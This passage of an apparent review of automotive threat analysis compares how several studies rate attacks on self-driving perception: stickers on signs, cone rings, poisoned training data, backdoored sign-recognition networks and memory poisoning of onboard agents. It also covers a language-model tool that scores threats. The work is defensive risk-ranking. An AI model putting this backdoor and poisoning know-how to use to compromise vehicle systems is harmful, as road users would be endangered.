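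The sticker attack rises two of the four feasibility classes, from low to high, solely because of the lower time score. Lowering only the time score gives a total of 11, which is still high feasibility, while lowering only the expertise score gives 21, which is still low. Time has this effect because its score jumps from 4 points to 17 when the work takes more than one month. If AI shortened the work from five months to five weeks, the rating wouldn't change, but saving one more week would raise feasibility by two classes.

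The feasibility of the employee's backdoor rises above medium only if both scores fall, because either change alone gives 15 points. The outsider gains very little from AI help, because it doesn't provide access to the manufacturer's training process or knowledge of its confidential design. Even with no points for time or expertise, the outsider's total would be 21 and feasibility only low.

In Forescout's experiment with industrial controllers, AI saved time but still needed experts to guide it. This result supports the lower time score better than the lower expertise score. The experiment did not measure sticker design, so applying its result to stickers is an assumption.

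Publishing an attack can have the same effect as AI help. Breier and Hou score a hardware attack that uses an electromagnetic pulse to disturb the check a vehicle computer makes when it starts or installs an update. The first attacker, who has to work out the method, gets 27 points. Once the method is public, an attacker who owns the vehicle gets 11, someone in a workshop 15, and someone who has to reach another person's car unnoticed 21. The same attack can therefore receive any of the four feasibility ratings, depending on who carries it out and whether the method is public.

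### Published rankings and how they disagree

Kühr and colleagues rated attacks on every stage from the street scene to the software that interprets the image. They mention 35 attack papers in the text, but their table rates 38, with 13 rated high risk (4 or 5), 12 medium (3) and 13 low. The highest-rated attacks involve projected images, lasers aimed at traffic lights, and infrared light that cameras detect but people can't see. The six studies that used printed images, stickers or specially made objects in the scene were rated only 1 to 3, often because the researchers needed white-box knowledge.

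The team changed the standard's method in ways that affect the ranking. It left out time, arguing that most of the attacks exploit hardware characteristics and that the factor would lose its meaning, but kept the same thresholds for the total score. Leaving out time can only make attacks look more feasible. Without its time score, the sticker in the worked example would drop from 24 points to 7 and move from low to high feasibility.

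The team also rated the window of opportunity by the distance at which an attack worked. An attack from as far as 100 metres gets no points, whereas one from within ten centimetres gets 10. Remote attacks on the software also get 10, because the attacker has to break in first. Under the annex's simplest method, by contrast, a network attack is the easiest kind. The matrix differs from the standard's example in two places. For instance, a severe but barely feasible attack has a risk value of 1 instead of 2, which would give the outsider's backdoor the same risk value as a harmless fault.

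Pavlitska and colleagues rated nine threats to camera perception on a three-level scale. They rated five as high risk, including all three that exploit a network's lack of robustness and both that exploit its poor generalisation. They rated three as medium risk and only one, a delay between perception and planning, as low risk.

Some of their reasons don't hold up well for a deliberate attack. They rate the feasibility of showing the network an unfamiliar object as medium because such an input is rare. It is rare in everyday traffic, but an attacker can put the object on the road. Under the five-factor scoring, an attack by someone who already knew of a suitable object might score only one point, for the window of opportunity, which means high feasibility. This wouldn't change the risk in their table, which is already high, but on the standard's matrix the risk of a severe threat would rise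 from 4 to 5. They rate the feasibility of using objects with impossible shapes as low because the system could detect them "if monitored", but the car may not have such a monitor.

The hazard analysis in the same paper has a similar problem. It assumes that the driver may be able to regain control after an implausible output, such as a false obstacle, but not after an altered input, because highly automated cars have no driver to fall back on. If there is no driver, nobody can correct an implausible output either, and the two hazards should get the same controllability rating.

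How feasible it is to poison training data depends on the attacker. Pavlitska and colleagues rate the attack as highly feasible, whereas Marchiori and colleagues set it aside. In the worked example, the employee's backdoor has 18 points and the outsider's has 46. The high rating fits an attack by an employee or a labelling contractor, or one through a public dataset that the manufacturer copies. Setting the attack aside fits an outsider facing a closed process. A table with a single row for data poisoning would misrate one of these cases.

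In *Risk Assessment and Threat Modeling for safe autonomous driving technology*, Wong Paz, Balan and colleagues (2025) used DREAD instead of the standard's method. They scored 42 threats for damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability, then averaged the five scores. Six threats share the top average of 3.8: altered visual input, poisoning of the decision-making model, false satellite-navigation signals, a data breach in the cloud, a flood of messages on the car's internal network and a false notice of a software update.

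Closely related threats in the list get very different scores. "Machine learning tampering" has the lowest average, 2.4, although it sounds much like the poisoning rated 3.8. Tampering with the environment, which the paper illustrates with printed images, averages 2.8 and gets 1 for exploitability, while altered visual input gets 4 for exploitability. The first seven threats all get 1 for affected users and the last 24 all get 3 or 4, which looks more like a change of standard partway through the scoring than a difference between the threats.

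Three of the printed averages also don't match their factor scores. A software attack on the modem should average 3.2 instead of 2.6, which would move it from near the bottom of the list to the middle. Even correct averages can mislead, because high scores on other factors make up for low damage. Smashing the sensors and tampering with the environment both average 2.8, though their damage scores are 2 and 4.

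The table compares the assessments on the two kinds of attack that appear most often.

| Assessment | Altered signs and objects | Poisoned data or model |
|---|---|---|
| Kühr and colleagues | 1 to 3 out of 5 | Not rated |
| Pavlitska and colleagues | High | High |
| Wong Paz and colleagues | 3.8 or 2.8, depending on the entry | 3.8 or 2.4, depending on the entry |

The teams disagreed partly because they rated different things. Kühr and colleagues assessed particular experiments, based on the knowledge and equipment the experimenters used, while the other two teams assessed general descriptions. A general description is closer to what a manufacturer needs, but whether it scores high or low depends more on how the raters interpret it.

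Eslami and Yu use a severity matrix to show how their fifteen threats to AI agents would affect each part of an agentic vehicle and where protection is most urgent. Severity corresponds to impact, so a manufacturer would also have to rate feasibility before comparing these threats with attacks that use a sticker or a cone. Some threats apply only to certain designs. Memory poisoning, for example, only affects systems that keep a memory. Eslami and Yu expect the number of possible attacks to grow as agents gain memory, planning and access to tools.

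### Whether two analysts would agree

There is evidence that analysts disagree, but little on how often. Breier and Hou cite Greiner and colleagues, who report from within the industry that the points method produces inconsistent results that often don't reflect reality. Analysts' interpretations of the window of opportunity varied especially widely. Breier and Hou also cite research on machine-learning models in automated driving, which concluded that a single value can't express the attacker's effort. They haven't measured consistency themselves and leave a study with independent teams to future work. Pavlitska and colleagues relied on their own judgement and didn't have other experts check it.

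Marques and colleagues rate the standard's headlamp example with scores from CAPEC, the catalogue of attack patterns. The low-beam attack gets 2 either way, but the forged signal gets 3 instead of the standard's 4. They attribute the difference to how they calculate feasibility and suggest that their value may be more realistic. But based on their own matrix, the difference appears to come from impact. They place feasibility in the middle class, much as the standard's example does, and would have arrived at 4 if they had given the attack the highest impact. CAPEC describes severity for a typical computer system, so its ratings don't account for a car hitting a tree when its headlamps go out.

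Disagreement between analysts matters most when a threat's total is near the boundary between two feasibility ratings. The sticker in the worked example has 24 points, the highest total that still counts as low feasibility. If a colleague rated the window of opportunity as moderate instead of easy, because people live opposite the sign, the total would be 27 and the risk value would fall from 3 to 2. Breier and Hou mention that companies commonly reduce risks rated 3 or higher, so only the original rating would require a countermeasure. A company could find out how often this happens by having two teams rate the same twenty threats separately and counting the threats that only one team places above its threshold for action.

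### Letting software do the scoring

A language model can apply the same scoring instructions to thousands of attack paths. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents DefenseWeaver, which uses several language-model agents. Analysts describe a vehicle's components and connections and name a threat. One agent then proposes attack steps for each component, another joins the steps into an attack tree, and a third rates feasibility and impact. In one vehicle network with just over 100 threats, the system gave 37 a risk value of 3 or more, including two rated 5.

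The system's main advantage is that it accounts for each component's software version and interfaces. For two cars with the same route from the entertainment system to the door-control computer, it found different attacks and gave one car a risk value of 3 and the other 4. The team and the manufacturers confirmed 11 attack paths on four vehicles, and the companies responsible fixed them. However, the team considered testing only paths with at least medium feasibility. The tests therefore showed that some of the high ratings were justified, but couldn't reveal dangerous paths that the system had rated too low.

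Yang and colleagues also compared the system's attack trees with those of seven human experts. The system's trees scored 105% higher for novelty and about 44% higher for how well they matched the actual vehicle. The system took 0.43 minutes per case, 98.8% less than the experts, who must have taken roughly 36 minutes. The same seven experts rated the trees, but none rated their own. The comparison did not assess the risk values, so it provides little evidence of whether the system scores threats correctly.

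Yang and colleagues score a chain of steps by taking the highest score of any step for each factor. This makes sense for equipment, which an attacker can reuse, but not for time. Three successive steps of one month each would get 4 points for time, although the attack takes three months and should get 17. The system also looks up scores from earlier reports when it rates a new step. This should make its ratings more consistent, but it can carry an old misjudgement into later analyses.

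Analysts using DefenseWeaver still choose the threats and describe the vehicle. The results would include a sticker attack on the camera only if someone listed the camera's view as an entry point. In a drone case study, DefenseWeaver suggested false navigation signals and electromagnetic interference with a motion sensor, so it can handle attacks through sensors when the description includes them. The team didn't test the drone attacks on a real aircraft.

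### Requiring evidence for a low rating

Breier and Hou address a different problem. A low feasibility rating is often an untested claim that the design will resist attack. Their method has four main rules. Analysts rate how feasible the attack is for someone copying a known method, not for the person who first developed it. They assume the attacker has the widest access of anyone who could cause the damage, and that person may be the vehicle's owner. They give no credit for resistance until someone has provided evidence of it, and then they use the values the evidence supports.

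In an invented but typical example, the annex's two simpler methods gave every physical attack path a risk value of 1 or 2. In one of these paths, the attacker used an unlocked service port to read a secret shared by all vehicles of that type. The new rules raised five of the seven physical paths to 4 or 5. One stayed at 2 because the supplier had provided test results.

The paper also examines ten published attacks on automotive hardware and finds that its method would have required evidence about all of them if their impact was at least major. All ten attacks succeeded, so they can't show how often the method would require expensive tests of a part that was already secure.

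Breier and Hou exclude sensor spoofing and supply-chain manipulation, which they say need their own interpretation of feasibility. The rule about evidence would still be useful for cameras. To rate an attack that hides a road sign from a car as barely feasible, a manufacturer would have to show that the car had recognised altered signs in tests. Without that evidence, the manufacturer couldn't lower the rating on the grounds that a monitor might exist or that the network is secret.

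Their comparison of attack paths also applies to attacks on road signs. If an easier attack causes at least as much damage as a more sophisticated one, analysts should deal with the easier one first. Putting a bag over a stop sign takes no expertise and hides the sign from every car, so a manufacturer worried about stickers that make a car misread the sign should first check what its car does when a sign is missing. A car that also uses a map to determine where it must stop is protected against both attacks.

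### Other ways to set the order

Instead of estimating feasibility, analysts can rank attacks by how far somebody has demonstrated them. A simple scale might have four levels.

| Level of demonstration | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Stored images or data | The network can give the wrong output |
| A physical object or signal in front of a sensor | The effect survives distance, light and the camera |
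| A whole vehicle in a simulator or on a test track | The wrong output changes how the vehicle moves |
| A product on sale, or an incident in public | The attack works on a system that people use |

The cones reach the highest level, and so does the sticker for certain functions of certain cars, though only as far as the dashboard display. *VillainNet*'s backdoor is at the lowest level because the researchers tested it only on stored images. This ranking is based on events instead of guesses, but it also reflects what researchers can afford to test and what companies disclose. An attack that nobody has tried on a car may still be harmful. A manufacturer that waited for an attack to reach the highest level would start working on a backdoor only after cars with it were on the road.

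Demonstrations also depend on realistic test objects. Fernández Llorca, Hamon and colleagues warn in *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (2024) that developers could tune a system to react to standard dummies but not to pedestrians in different clothing. The European New Car Assessment Programme announces its test procedures in advance, so manufacturers can prepare for them. A defence that passes a published sticker test could likewise fail against other stickers, which attackers could design after reading the test.

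According to Pavlitska and colleagues, Grosse and Alahi assessed published attacks on various driving tasks by exposure and severity, without a complete TARA. In a HARA, exposure means how often a driving situation occurs, but for attacks it has to describe how open a system is to attackers.

A company can also start with the worst consequence, as analysts do in STPA-Sec. It might begin with "many cars ignore a stop sign on the same day" and look for everything that could cause it. The backdoor would rank first, because the manufacturer may install the same network in every car. The sticker would rank second, because it affects the cars that pass one sign, and the cones would rank last unless somebody threatened a passenger.

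Ranking by consequence has a practical advantage over ranking by feasibility. Vehicles may stay in service for well over a decade, and attacks become easier in that time as attackers learn and tools improve, while the harm a car can do at a junction hardly changes. But nearly every function of a car can kill someone in some circumstances. If half the risks on the list are severe, the company can't decide where to start from consequence alone, and it may neglect attacks that annoy its customers every week.

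Breier and Hou narrow the list by also asking whether a successful attack stays with one vehicle. For a severe impact confined to one vehicle, they accept a summary of a supplier's tests unless somebody has already published a comparable attack. If the result spreads to other vehicles or defeats a check that other protections depend on, the manufacturer needs full test results for realistic hardware. They deliberately leave feasibility out of this decision because the tests are supposed to establish it.

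### Avoiding, reducing, sharing or accepting a risk

After ranking the risks, the manufacturer chooses among four treatments. One is to avoid a risk by removing its source. In Breier and Hou's example, the engineers replace the secret that all vehicles share with a method that stores only a public key in the car, so the car no longer holds a secret to steal. A company could also choose not to give an onboard agent long-term memory. Waymo avoided a risk temporarily when it took its cars off US freeways while it worked on a remedy.

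Reducing a risk means making the attack harder or limiting its effects. Pavlitska and colleagues choose this for eight of their nine threats, with measures such as more varied training data, checks for physically impossible detections and dataset monitoring. They accept the ninth, the delay between perception and planning, and recommend monitoring it.

A manufacturer can share a risk through insurance or a contract with a supplier. Either can cover the cost of a recall, but neither makes a pedestrian safer. When analysts share a risk, or accept one based on certain assumptions, the standard requires them to record their reasons. The record is useful if an assumption later stops holding. For example, analysts might accept the risk of a hidden sign because a driver is watching the road, and the company might then sell the same system for a driverless car.

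Ranking threats one by one can hide the value of a measure that helps against several. The next table gives a rough judgement for the three threats in the worked example.

| Measure | Ring of cones | Hidden sign | Backdoor in sign recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing signs with a current map | No | Yes | Yes, if the trigger makes the car misread a mapped sign |
| Training with altered signs | No | Partly | No |
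| Checking training data and purchased networks | No | No | Partly |
| Remote staff who can guide a car out | Partly | No | No |
| Reviewing unexplained stops and misreadings | Afterwards | Afterwards | Afterwards |

The map is the best single protection against the hidden sign, and it also limits the outsider's backdoor. In a ranking by threat, that backdoor has a risk value of 2 and might get no budget, but the map would reduce the risk at no extra cost. The map has to be correct, though, and the car needs a rule for roadworks, where a new sign may rightly contradict the map. Kühr and colleagues suggest studying digital roadside units that send information directly to cars. They found no research solely on defences in a camera's physical surroundings.

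Improvements that engineers make for ordinary driving can also help against attacks. High-dynamic-range imaging, for example, lets a camera record very bright and very dark areas together, which is useful in low sun or at the end of a tunnel. Kühr and colleagues tested this mode on one camera against one attack, a blinding light shone into the camera. The mode clearly reduced the overexposed area in the green and blue parts of the image, but less so in the red.

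Some measures reduce one risk and increase another. Wong Paz and colleagues recommend that a car under attack slow down gradually or hand over control. This would help when the camera and the map disagree about a stop sign, but it would also let people block robotaxis just by causing such a disagreement. Engineers therefore have to rate the risk from cones again after they add the protection against stickers.

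Defenders should also revisit a rating after other events. Breier and Hou list a change in the vehicle's design, the discovery of a new secret or decision that needs protection, and the publication of an attack on a component the vehicle uses. Retraining a neural network probably belongs on the list too.
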